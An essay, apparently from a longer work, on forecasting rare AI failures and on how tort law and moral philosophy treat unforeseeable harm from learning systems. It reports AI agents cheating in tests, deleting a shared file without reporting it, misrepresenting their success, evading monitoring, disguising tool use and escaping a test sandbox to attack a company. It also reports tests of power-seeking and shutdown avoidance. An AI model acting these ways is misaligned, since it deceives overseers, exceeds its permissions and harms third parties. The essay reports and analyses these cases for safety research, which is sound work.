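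The larger a set of queries, the more dangerous its worst query is likely to be. To forecast how quickly the danger grows, Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect that if you plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, the points for the highest scores will fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers drew a line through the points for the ten highest scores in their test and extended it to the number of queries they expected after release.

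Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous 0.1% of at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two thresholds, the natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a quarter, from −9.2 to −6.9. If the line stays straight, the logarithm will shrink by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 50. Somebody who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no harmful output.

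In the main experiment, a language model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers tested them on two Claude models and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. This fell to 72% across all their settings, some of which had only 100 test queries. The average error was about a factor of fifty, so the other forecasts must have been far off, but most of these misses involved tiny probabilities and were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

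Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful output. This is the robot calculation with a different p for each query. They found that this chance could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful output, the chance that at least one will is 63%.

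The researchers also tested the method on misaligned actions, such as choosing to gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts were accurate again, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently when it can take real actions. Deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas real ones may be millions of times larger. The researchers also always drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source.

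Schwarzer and Niekum studied what happens when a rare and dangerous kind of query is absent from the test. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line through them will be too low. They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This is a worse record than Jones and colleagues had, and forecasting too low is the more dangerous error.

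Schwarzer and Niekum trained the models to be easier to forecast instead of looking for a better forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly made a forecast from a small set of inputs, compared it with the results on a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They allowed only adjustments that lowered a risk score, because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming reliably dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the typical improvement was only about threefold. Still, the result means that makers of learning systems have some control over how well they can predict their systems' worst failures.

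Other researchers try to measure very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* deals with outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too rare to find by plain sampling. Its method divides the route to a rare event into stages and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be divided into nine stages with a one in ten chance each, which a tester can measure quite easily.

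### Replaying old conversations

Before releasing some models, OpenAI forecast how often they would misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. It then counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, it counts again in live traffic to check the forecasts. Half of them were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate.

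*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more sober account of the same work. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can probably reduce.

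OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which is also the invented injury rate of the lifting robot. For common misbehaviour, though, a company that uses the method has a list of the ways its product will go wrong, and an approximate rate for each, before release.

### Cheating rates

Outsiders can measure rates too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

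| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate, 62.8%, is nearly eighty times the lowest, 0.8%, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Small differences mean much less. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might be about as honest as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as dishonest as Gemini 4 Neon. Nobody can predict which task Gemini 3.8 Flash will cheat on next, but a company that gives it a hundred similar tasks should expect it to cheat on dozens of them.

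These rates belong to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a customer's tasks may offer more or fewer temptations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Such counts may well be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

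A low rate of one kind of harm also doesn't guarantee a low rate of another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### Risk, uncertainty and unlisted harms

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate or estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A lifting robot with a record of several million lifts in care homes presents a risk in this sense. If the maker sells it to a hospital for patients who have just had surgery, everyone can see that it might tear somebody's stitches, but nobody has any basis for estimating the rate of this kind of harm.

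An incident in July 2026 was probably of this sort. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. People had worried for years about AI systems escaping from test environments, but it is difficult to see what data anyone could have used to estimate how often this would happen.

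Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty is less sharp here than it sounds. Ten thousand lifts without an injury make an injury rate above 1 in 3,300 implausible, though they don't establish the exact rate. Most makers have good estimates for common failures, loose upper limits for rare ones, and little more than guesses for new conditions.

A maker can deal with many unlisted kinds of harm by counting outcomes instead of causes. If it records every injury that needs a doctor, its count will include Tom's wrenched shoulders even if it didn't think of the gesture and the lawnmower beforehand.

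A maker can also estimate how much its list of known failures is missing. Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good worked out a method that ecologists now use for species they haven't yet seen. For failures, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past failures that were the only one of their kind. If a maker has recorded 50 failures, and five of them were each the only one of their kind, there is about a 10% chance that the next will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't predict what the new failure will be or how much damage it will do.

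Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour more directly, by having an automated auditor read the simulated replies. In a retrospective test, the auditor flagged calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers found in the live ChatGPT traffic they studied. This would have warned OpenAI about it before release. But an auditor can only report what it recognises as misbehaviour, and a count of injuries includes only what somebody reports as an injury. Suppose the lifting robot is so comfortable that residents stop using their legs, and over two years many lose the ability to stand. Every lift would be recorded as a success, and the maker would have an excellent injury rate until somebody thought to measure leg strength.

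## How generally a harm may be described and still count as foreseen

On the invented figures used earlier, the maker of a thousand lifting robots can expect about 36 injuries a year. Suppose that one injury in ten is a wrenched shoulder, and that one wrenched shoulder in a thousand happens because a resident makes an odd gesture while a lawnmower is running. The chance of at least one injury this year is then practically 100%, and the chance of at least one wrenched shoulder is about 97%. The chance of a wrenched shoulder caused in that particular way is about 0.4%, or about one every 270 years on average.

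Tom's accident fits all three descriptions, and we have to choose one before we can ask how likely the accident was or whether the maker could have foreseen it. Adding detail to the description of an event can lower its probability but never raise it, because every accident that fits the detailed description also fits the general one. A lawyer can therefore make the accident look more foreseeable by calling it an injury, or less foreseeable by mentioning the lawnmower.

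### Tay at five levels

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned in operation, on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it was parroting users and then producing racially and politically charged posts of its own. The technology site Motherboard described the result as racist and Holocaust-denying. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised two days after the launch.

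Here is the same failure in increasing detail:

| Description | Could Microsoft have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Tay did some harm | Yes, but so could the maker of almost anything |
| Tay posted something offensive | Yes, and it had built a lot of filtering, presumably for this reason |
| Users deliberately got Tay to post something offensive | Yes, since it had prepared for many types of abuse |
| On Tay's first day, a coordinated group used one particular weakness to make it post racist abuse | Microsoft didn't, and whether it should have is open to argument |
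| Tay posted those exact words at those exact times | No |

Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes the failure at the fourth level. Microsoft wrote that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Loop's short comment on the apology, also titled *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), called the outcome and Twitter's reaction entirely predictable, which is a judgement at about the second or third level. The two don't really disagree about what anyone knew, because you can expect people on Twitter to try to corrupt a chatbot without knowing which trick will work.

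Microsoft had some reason not to expect the abuse. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users, and Motherboard noted that it had never met with the same kind of abuse. But Twitter was well known for abusive language, so XiaoIce's record was a poor guide to what would happen there. Microsoft also didn't use the word "specific" as an excuse. It took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which suggests it thought the possibility could have been seen. It added that it couldn't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so it expected more surprises of the same general sort.

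### From direct consequences to foreseeable kinds

Judges have been choosing between descriptions like these for well over a century, mostly in cases about fires, ships and explosions. In *Re Polemis* (1921), the English Court of Appeal avoided the choice by not requiring that the actual damage be foreseeable. Stevedores working on a chartered ship carelessly knocked a board into the hold. The board struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, although a falling board might well have done some damage. The court held the charterers liable for the loss of the whole ship because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

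Under that rule, a careless person is liable for any harm that follows directly from the carelessness, even if they foresaw nothing like it. If the makers of a learning system had been careless in any way, arguing that the machine surprised them would seldom help.

The rule in *Re Polemis* lasted forty years, until the Privy Council declared it no longer good law in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound No. 1*, after a ship whose engineers had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney harbour. According to Justia's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the oil drifted to a wharf and gathered there, then later caught fire and did extensive damage. After hearing a distinguished scientist, the trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have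 known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. They could have known that it would make a mess, and some of it did congeal on the wharf owners' slipways, but the owners claimed nothing for that.

The Privy Council thought it unjust to make a person pay for every direct consequence, however grave, of a slight lapse that had some trivial foreseeable result. It also imagined two neighbours who suffer the same unforeseeable damage, only one of whom suffers some small foreseeable damage as well. If foreseeing the small damage were enough, that neighbour could recover for everything and the other for nothing. The judges thought the oil on the slipways was as irrelevant to liability for the fire as a trespass on one field is to a trespass on another. The wharf owners lost their negligence claim because damage was recoverable only if it was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have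 foreseen".

This is a good argument for looking at the damage that occurred, but it doesn't settle what kind of damage that was. The judges classed it as damage by fire. They quoted an earlier judge's remark that liability for nervous shock depends on foreseeing injury by shock, and replaced "shock" with "fire". If they had classed it as damage to a wharf by spilled oil, the wharf's owners would have had a strong case.

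### The lamp, the cauldron and the boat

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an eight-year-old boy won damages in the House of Lords for an explosion that no expert would have expected. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving a nine-foot manhole open inside a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. The boy and his ten-year-old uncle took a lamp down to explore. After they climbed out, the boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, with flames thirty feet high. The boy fell in and was severely burned.

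The Scottish courts had rejected the boy's claim. They accepted that a child might burn himself on a lamp or fall down the hole, but an explosion had caused these injuries, and that was unforeseeable. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Guest said that an explosion was just one way of getting burned. Lord Jenkins found it absurd that a boy could claim if he upset a lamp and set his clothes alight, but not if the lamp blew up in his face. Lord Pearce thought it would be unfair to require very precise foresight, because accidents can happen in innumerable ways.

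Lord Reid wrote that the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". That description fits Tom's robot well. He set one limit, that a defendant is not liable if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable. It didn't matter that the burns were much worse than anyone would have expected. He also distinguished an odd accident from one with a separate cause. In an earlier case, someone had spilled a tea urn and scalded some children. Lord Reid agreed that if the urn had spilled because the ceiling fell on it, the ceiling's fall would have been the cause, and no one would have been liable for carelessly failing to move the children.

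Later the same year, another burned claimant relied on the boy's case and lost, in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). The factory where he was hurt heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. A workman accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty, who had come in with a message for the foreman. Experiments after the accident showed that the cover gave off water at that heat, and the water turned to steam. Factories in Britain and America had used such covers for over twenty years without anyone suspecting this.

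Everyone knew that a falling object might cause a splash. Doughty's lawyer argued that the eruption was a big splash, because in both cases hot liquid leaves the bath and burns a bystander. The judges refused to treat them as one kind of accident. A splash happens when something hits the surface, and it would have reached about a foot, whereas the eruption came from a chemical change below the surface and threw liquid over a wide area. Lord Pearce had called the explosion in *Hughes* a variant of the foreseeable, but he said it would be "quite unrealistic" to call the eruption a variant of splashing.

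The trial judge had found for Doughty on different reasoning, which is directly relevant to learning systems. He reasoned that some substances were commonly known to explode at such temperatures. The employer therefore had to take every precaution to keep anything that could explode out of the bath, even things it had no reason to think would explode. Lord Justice Diplock replied that the employer would then be using the furnace at its peril. However carefully it checked a substance, an explosion would prove that the substance could explode, and the employer would have to pay. In his view this amounted to strict liability.

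One could similarly argue that because everyone knows learning systems cause unexpected harm, their makers must prevent whatever harm results. Diplock's reply works against that argument too, but it works less well against a claim like Tom's. The factory had only general knowledge about substances and good reason to think the cover was a safe one, whereas the robot's maker knows that this particular machine may pull too hard.

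In 2000 the House of Lords had to decide how specifically to describe the foreseeable harm in a case about an abandoned boat. The boat had stood since 1987 beside some council flats in London, where children played. According to Quimbee's *Jolley v. Sutton London Borough Council*, the council put a sticker on it in December 1988, warning people not to touch it and promising to remove it within seven days, but never did. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, two boys aged 14 and 13 tried to repair the boat, which looked sound but was rotten, and propped it up with a car jack and some wood. It fell on one of them, Justin Jolley, and crushed his spine.

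The council admitted that it had been negligent in leaving the boat there, since a small child might fall through the planks, but it denied that it could have foreseen this accident. The Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Woolf, quoted in *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley*, could not find it foreseeable that boys would work underneath a propped-up boat, even making full allowance for the unpredictability of children. The House of Lords described the risk more generally and reversed the decision. According to e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton*, the judges took the risk to be that children would meddle with the boat and be physically hurt in some way, as Jolley was.

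Lord Hoffmann also argued that the council should have removed the boat anyway, to protect children from minor injuries, and that removing it would have prevented this accident at no extra cost. The council could therefore hardly object that guarding against the larger risk was too burdensome.

American courts can be just as relaxed about harms that come about in strange ways. In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (Supreme Court of Mississippi, 1949), a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room with an open-flame gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of one of the machines, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded and killed him. The court upheld the verdict against his employer. Anyone can foresee that gasoline vapour near an open flame may explode, even if nobody would foresee that a rat would bring the two together.

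### Any accident, described to order

A sceptic could say that the judges in all these cases decided who should win and then picked a description to suit. Witt and Savige take this objection seriously in *Foreseeability Conventions* (2023) and trace it through a century of American legal thought. Leon Green, one of the leading tort scholars of his time, called foreseeability a word that could absorb any meaning. His colleague Clarence Morris conceded that any jury would call some ordinary accidents foreseeable and some freakish ones unforeseeable. But he thought most disputed accidents fall between these extremes, where a general description makes the accident foreseeable and a detailed one makes it unforeseeable. He found no authoritative guide to how a court should describe the facts.

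The philosopher Michael Moore, who builds on Donald Davidson's work on how causal claims depend on description, calls this the multiple description problem. In his view, the problem arises because the same event has many true descriptions and can be foreseeable under some but not others. A better definition of "foreseeable" wouldn't help, because the word isn't ambiguous and the vagueness at its edges doesn't cause the problem.

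Witt and Savige's two main examples are American. In *Palsgraf* (1928), railway guards helping a passenger onto a moving train knocked a small parcel wrapped in newspaper from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and a weighing scale some way down the platform fell on Mrs Palsgraf. She sued the railway and lost. In *Kinsman Transit* (1964), a badly moored cargo ship broke loose on an icy river in Buffalo and knocked another ship free. Both ships hit a drawbridge that its operator had failed to raise, and jammed there. The wreckage dammed the river, which flooded property for three miles upstream, and the property owners won their case.

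The table gives one true description of each accident that favours the victim and another that favours the defendant.

| Case | General description | Detailed description | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Palsgraf* | Careless guards hurt someone on the platform | A dropped newspaper parcel explodes and a distant scale falls on a woman | Defendant |
| *Wagon Mound No. 1* | Spilled oil damages a wharf | Furnace oil catches fire on open water | Defendant |
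| *Hughes* | A child playing with a lamp gets burned | Paraffin vapour explodes in a manhole | Victim |
| *Doughty* | Hot liquid from a bath burns a bystander | A cover believed to be safe gives off steam and causes an eruption | Defendant |
| *Kinsman Transit* | A drifting ship damages riverside property | Two ships jam in a drawbridge and dam a river | Victims |
| *Jolley* | A child meddling with a derelict boat gets hurt | A boat falls on a teenager who has jacked it up to repair it | Victim |

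The possible descriptions of a harm don't themselves show which one a court will choose. Owen (2009), in *Figuring Foreseeability*, calls foreseeability the great paradox of tort because it is one of the law's most vital moral tethers and also its most elusive.

Witt and Savige argue that lawyers go on using foreseeability because courts seldom apply the bare idea. For situations that keep recurring, lawyers, judges and juries have settled on conventions that largely determine what counts as foreseeable. Some of these conventions govern how much detail a court uses to describe a harm. Courts describe harms fairly generally in tort but require particulars in contract. The classic contract case is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's crankshaft late. Under its rule, a miller can recover lost profits only if the carrier knew, when they made the contract, of the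 special circumstances that would cause the loss. This requirement makes sense in contract because the parties can discuss their risks in advance, which a pedestrian and the driver who hits him cannot do.

Criminal courts also require a detailed description of the foreseeable harm, to avoid harsh punishment. After an explosion at a chewing gum factory killed six workers, New York's highest court found that particular explosion unforeseeable for the purpose of prosecution, although the company knew that the dust in the building might explode. By the same reasoning, a robot's maker might owe damages for a death without being guilty of a crime.

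Other conventions settle the question by rule. A defendant who injures someone with a weak heart or a thin skull has to pay for the unusually bad result. In an Iowa case, a man with heart disease seemed to suffer only minor injuries in a highway collision, but he died of a heart attack six days later. The court allowed his estate to claim for the death. If a doctor treats an accident victim badly, American courts also hold the person who caused the accident liable for the extra injury, without asking whether anyone could have foreseen that particular mistake.

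This is a convincing account of how a standard can be indeterminate in theory and still usable in practice. It explains the two burning cases of 1963 less well. Both were tort cases and one judge sat on both, yet the courts described the harm at different levels of generality. The thin-skull convention couldn't help Doughty, because it adds to the damages for an injury the defendant is already liable for, and no splash had touched him. The account also offers limited guidance on new machines, because conventions grow out of repeated cases, and courts have not yet seen many in which a robot injured a resident for reasons nobody can find. Witt and Savige themselves warn that conventions depend on agreement about what the law is for, and that this agreement is weakening.

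The convention judges usually follow in describing what happened is also of limited interest to somebody who wants to know whom to blame. Tom's friend isn't bound by it. Moral philosophers discuss a slightly different version of the question of how generally to describe a harm when they write about kinds and instances.

### What the precaution was for

A court can decide how generally to describe a harm by looking at why the defendant's conduct was careless. It asks what the defendant should have done differently, which possible harms were reasons to do so, and whether the victim's harm was among them. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts takes this approach, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. An official comment adds that those risks need only include the general sort of harm that the victim suffered.

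Witt and Savige trace the idea back at least to an English case of 1874, *Gorris v Scott*. A law required ships to keep livestock in pens. A shipowner ignored it, and the sea washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the owner of the sheep lost, because Parliament had required pens to stop animals infecting one another. A standard American example is a cook who keeps rat poison beside the stove. The cook is liable to anyone who eats food the poison gets into, but not to a delivery man injured when the heat makes the poison explode.

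Reasons for taking care seem to come at a natural level of detail. A useful reason has to be specific enough to call for a particular precaution and general enough to cover every occasion on which the precaution would help. Suppose a cook is told to keep poison away from the stove. "Something bad might happen" is too general a reason, since it would be just as good a reason to move the salt. Saying that the poison might fall into the soup on Tuesday is too specific, because the cook should keep it away on Wednesday too.

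For Tay, this means describing the harm more narrowly than "some harm" but more broadly than the exact posts. A company should put filters on a chatbot that learns from strangers because they may get it to repeat or produce abuse, whether they act alone or together, and whichever weakness they find. If Microsoft's precautions fell short of what was reasonable (which the apology doesn't settle), then the specific attack was only the way a familiar danger came about, which makes Tay look much more like the lamp case than the cauldron case.

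Witt and Savige aren't persuaded by the reply, because a court still has to choose how to describe the risk. The badly moored ship in Buffalo created a risk of collisions and a risk of property damage, and only the broader description obviously includes a flood. They especially criticize an example from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote a classic book on causation in law. Someone carelessly fires a revolver and hits an inkpot that he didn't know was there, and the ink ruins some linen. Hart and Honoré call the damage to the linen unforeseeable, because nobody would mention spilled ink when explaining why it was careless to fire the gun. Witt and Savige find this nonsensical, since there is no logical reason to exclude stained linen from damaged property.

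Logic doesn't settle which description of a harm to use, but Hart and Honoré were talking about the reasons people would give for taking care, and those aren't arbitrary. Asked why you shouldn't fire a revolver indoors, most people would say that the bullet might hit someone or break something. The ink case is borderline under that answer, since the bullet did break something and the breakage ruined the linen. One person will say that this is the sort of thing they meant and another that it isn't, and I can't see what fact about their reasons would show either of them to be wrong. So the reason for taking care narrows the choice of descriptions considerably but doesn't always reduce it to one.

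Judge Henry Friendly, who decided *Kinsman Transit*, narrowed the description further. He saw no reason to excuse a defendant from a large, unlikely harm if it was of the same general sort as the small, likely one, came from the same forces and fell on the same class of people. Asking which forces caused the harm helps to explain the 1963 results. In *Hughes*, flame ignited paraffin, as it would have in an ordinary lamp accident. In *Doughty*, steam threw out the liquid, whereas in a splash the falling object would have. The same question also helps with the oil in Sydney harbour, which people expected to stick but not to burn. You could still describe the forces more vaguely and call both of the dangers in *Doughty* "heat", but that would be a stretch.

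Lord Hoffmann's argument about the boat suggests a simpler test, under which a defendant is liable if the precaution it should have taken anyway would have prevented the harm. By itself, this test goes much too far. Pens would have kept the sheep on board, and keeping the oil in the ship would have prevented the fire. Almost any careless act that causes harm would meet the test, which would bring back something close to *Re Polemis*. The argument works better as a tie-breaker in cases like *Jolley*, where the harm already looks roughly like the one the precaution was meant to prevent.

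### Tom's shoulders and another resident's diagnosis

Suppose again that the maker of Tom's robot carelessly left out a force limit. The purpose of the limit is to keep the robot from wrenching a frail person's joints, whatever the cause of its mistake. Engineers fit such limits because they can't list all the causes. Tom's injury is therefore within that risk, and the gesture, the lawnmower and whatever happened among the robot's parameters are details of how it came about. An investigator may never find out what happened among the parameters, but Tom doesn't need to know that to show that the arm pulled too hard and that a limit would have stopped it.

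The maker's best argument would rely on *Doughty*: noise and an unusual signal combined in a way that nobody suspected, as heat and asbestos cement did in that case. But nobody had thought the cover in *Doughty* was dangerous, while a machine that pulls people out of chairs is an obvious danger to their shoulders. The lawnmower also differs from a falling ceiling, because it harmed Tom only by contributing to the robot's error. If the noise had startled him into letting go and falling, the missing limit would have played no part in his injury. If his joints were unusually brittle and a moderate wrench crippled him, the maker would have to pay for that too.

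Much of the unpredictability of learning systems concerns which input will set off a failure, why, and when. Tort law usually treats these as the manner of the accident, which the defendant need not have foreseen to be liable. The makers' ignorance protects them much better when the system causes a kind of harm that nobody was guarding against.

Suppose the robots also remember what residents tell them, to adapt to their preferences, and one robot repeats a resident's cancer diagnosis to another family. The maker should have checked every week what its robots had learned, but it carelessly didn't. A check would have caught both the diagnosis in the robot's memory and any habit of pulling too hard. The same lapse could then have led to a wrenched shoulder or a leaked diagnosis, and "harm to a resident from something the robot learned" accurately describes both.

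If the only reason for the weekly review was to keep the robots from pulling too hard, the leak falls outside the risk the review was meant to reduce. It is a different sort of harm, and it came from the robot's memory and speech, not its arm. The resident is then in the same position as the man with the sheep. The maker's injury statistics don't help her either, because thirty-six injuries a year make another injury nearly certain but are no evidence about leaks.

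She would do better to argue that the leak was foreseeable as a leak. She can't rely on the maker's having foreseen wrenched shoulders just because both can be called "harm". Any careful maker of a machine that listens to sick people, remembers what they say and talks to visitors has an obvious reason to worry about confidentiality, and so a second reason for the weekly review. If a court accepts that, it won't matter that nobody could have predicted whose diagnosis the robot would repeat, or to whom. Negligence may not be her best claim in any case, since the law of confidence and data protection law deal with leaks more directly.

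## Moral responsibility when no one could predict the act

Tom's friend might first consider blaming the people who made the robot. They could reply that they had no idea it was going to do that, and no way of finding out. People who can sincerely say this often escape blame. In 2004 Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines should escape it too, and that often nobody is then left to blame. He called this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems appropriate although there is nobody we could fairly blame.

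### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody who makes, sells or uses a learning machine can predict what it will do.
2. So none of them has control over what it does.
3. People are responsible only for what they have control over.
4. So none of them is responsible for what it does, and neither is anyone else.

Matthias says people have control over an action when they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives in light of those facts. He thinks ordinary machines allow this because they come with an operating manual that describes what the machine will do in normal use. Whoever switches the machine on takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Everyone knows how candles work, so it's your fault if you burn your house down with one, but it's the manufacturer's fault if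 the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to do that. The makers of a learning machine can't write a complete manual, because they don't know everything that should go in it.

Matthias gives the example of an executive who misses a meeting after waiting half an hour for a lift. The manufacturer points out that the lift had changed its own parameters since it was installed, to suit the traffic in the building. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, so Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold it responsible "for this specific behaviour of the machine".

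He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. For example, a technician on Earth might be steering a vehicle on Mars when it falls into a hole, with a sandstorm blocking the view and a twenty-minute signal delay. No one is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, and that we can't realistically do without the machines.

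People can often control a kind of outcome without being able to predict any instance of it, so the inference from unpredictability to lack of control is weaker than it looks. The lift's makers could add a rule, overriding the learned program, that any call more than five minutes old takes priority. Half-hour waits would become very rare, although the makers would be no better at predicting what the lift would do next. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Its makers could limit its speed indoors without foreseeing the gallop.

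Simple limits don't work for every machine. They can't stop a diagnostic system from making wrong diagnoses, because wrong diagnoses look just like right ones. But the makers of a robot that pulls people out of chairs had much more control than the argument implies.

### Two footnotes

Matthias adds in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual doesn't warn properly of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and says there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

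This concession is bigger than he makes it sound. A manufacturer can only warn people about dangers it knows of, so if it can be at fault for not warning them, its general knowledge of the danger already matters morally. And if a warning would have led the executive to leave ten minutes early and take the stairs, it seems artificial to hold the manufacturer responsible for the missing warning but not for the missed meeting.

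Warnings also don't seem to be enough. Someone who sells a very dangerous machine with an honest label may still be wrong to sell it, particularly if the people at risk aren't the ones who read the label. The manager of Tom's care home presumably read the robot's manual, but Tom, who just wanted to get out of his chair, probably hadn't.

In another footnote, Matthias grants that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. His example is that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. But he says this is no guarantee against errors, and therefore "not a useful answer" to the question of responsibility.

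Responsibility doesn't usually depend on a guarantee, so a statistic can matter even though it guarantees nothing about the next lift. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway may know only that about one in ten will hit a car, but that is enough for us to blame him when one does. The lift example also makes statistics look more irrelevant than they are, because it leaves out what happens in the other 3% of lifts. Nobody would care if those lifts were a little slow, but if they trapped people overnight, people would immediately ask whether the manufacturer knew the figure.

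Matthias himself relies on error rates in a different example. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a patient serious financial and emotional trouble, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for one. He argues that the programmer did the best he could by making the less dangerous error the more common one, and that the machine's limitations were known beforehand. He adds that society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.

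This is a sensible defence, but every part of it is about rates. If the programmer had carelessly built a system that often missed cancers, the same reasoning would count against him, even though he would be no better able to predict which patients it would fail. So a statistical fact can be a very useful answer after all, at least when we want to know whether people behaved well in building a machine.

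### Parents, pet owners and employers

Marino and Tamburrini reject the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. They think Matthias wrongly applies a requirement for moral responsibility to every kind of responsibility. Societies have long had rules for harm that nobody clearly caused or controlled. Parents sometimes answer for damage done by their children, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for their workers. Producers answer for their goods on the principle that whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens. We don't begin any of these cases by asking whether the person could have predicted the particular event. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that we can adapt these rules to learning robots, and that there is no responsibility gap.

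This is a good reply if the question is who should pay, and Matthias invites it by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. But it doesn't settle whether Tom's friend should be angry. Marino and Tamburrini say openly that they are moving from moral responsibility to another concept, and that the supposed gap concerns only moral responsibility. An employer may have to pay for an accident caused by a driver she chose and trained carefully, even if she did nothing wrong and the victim has no reason to resent her.

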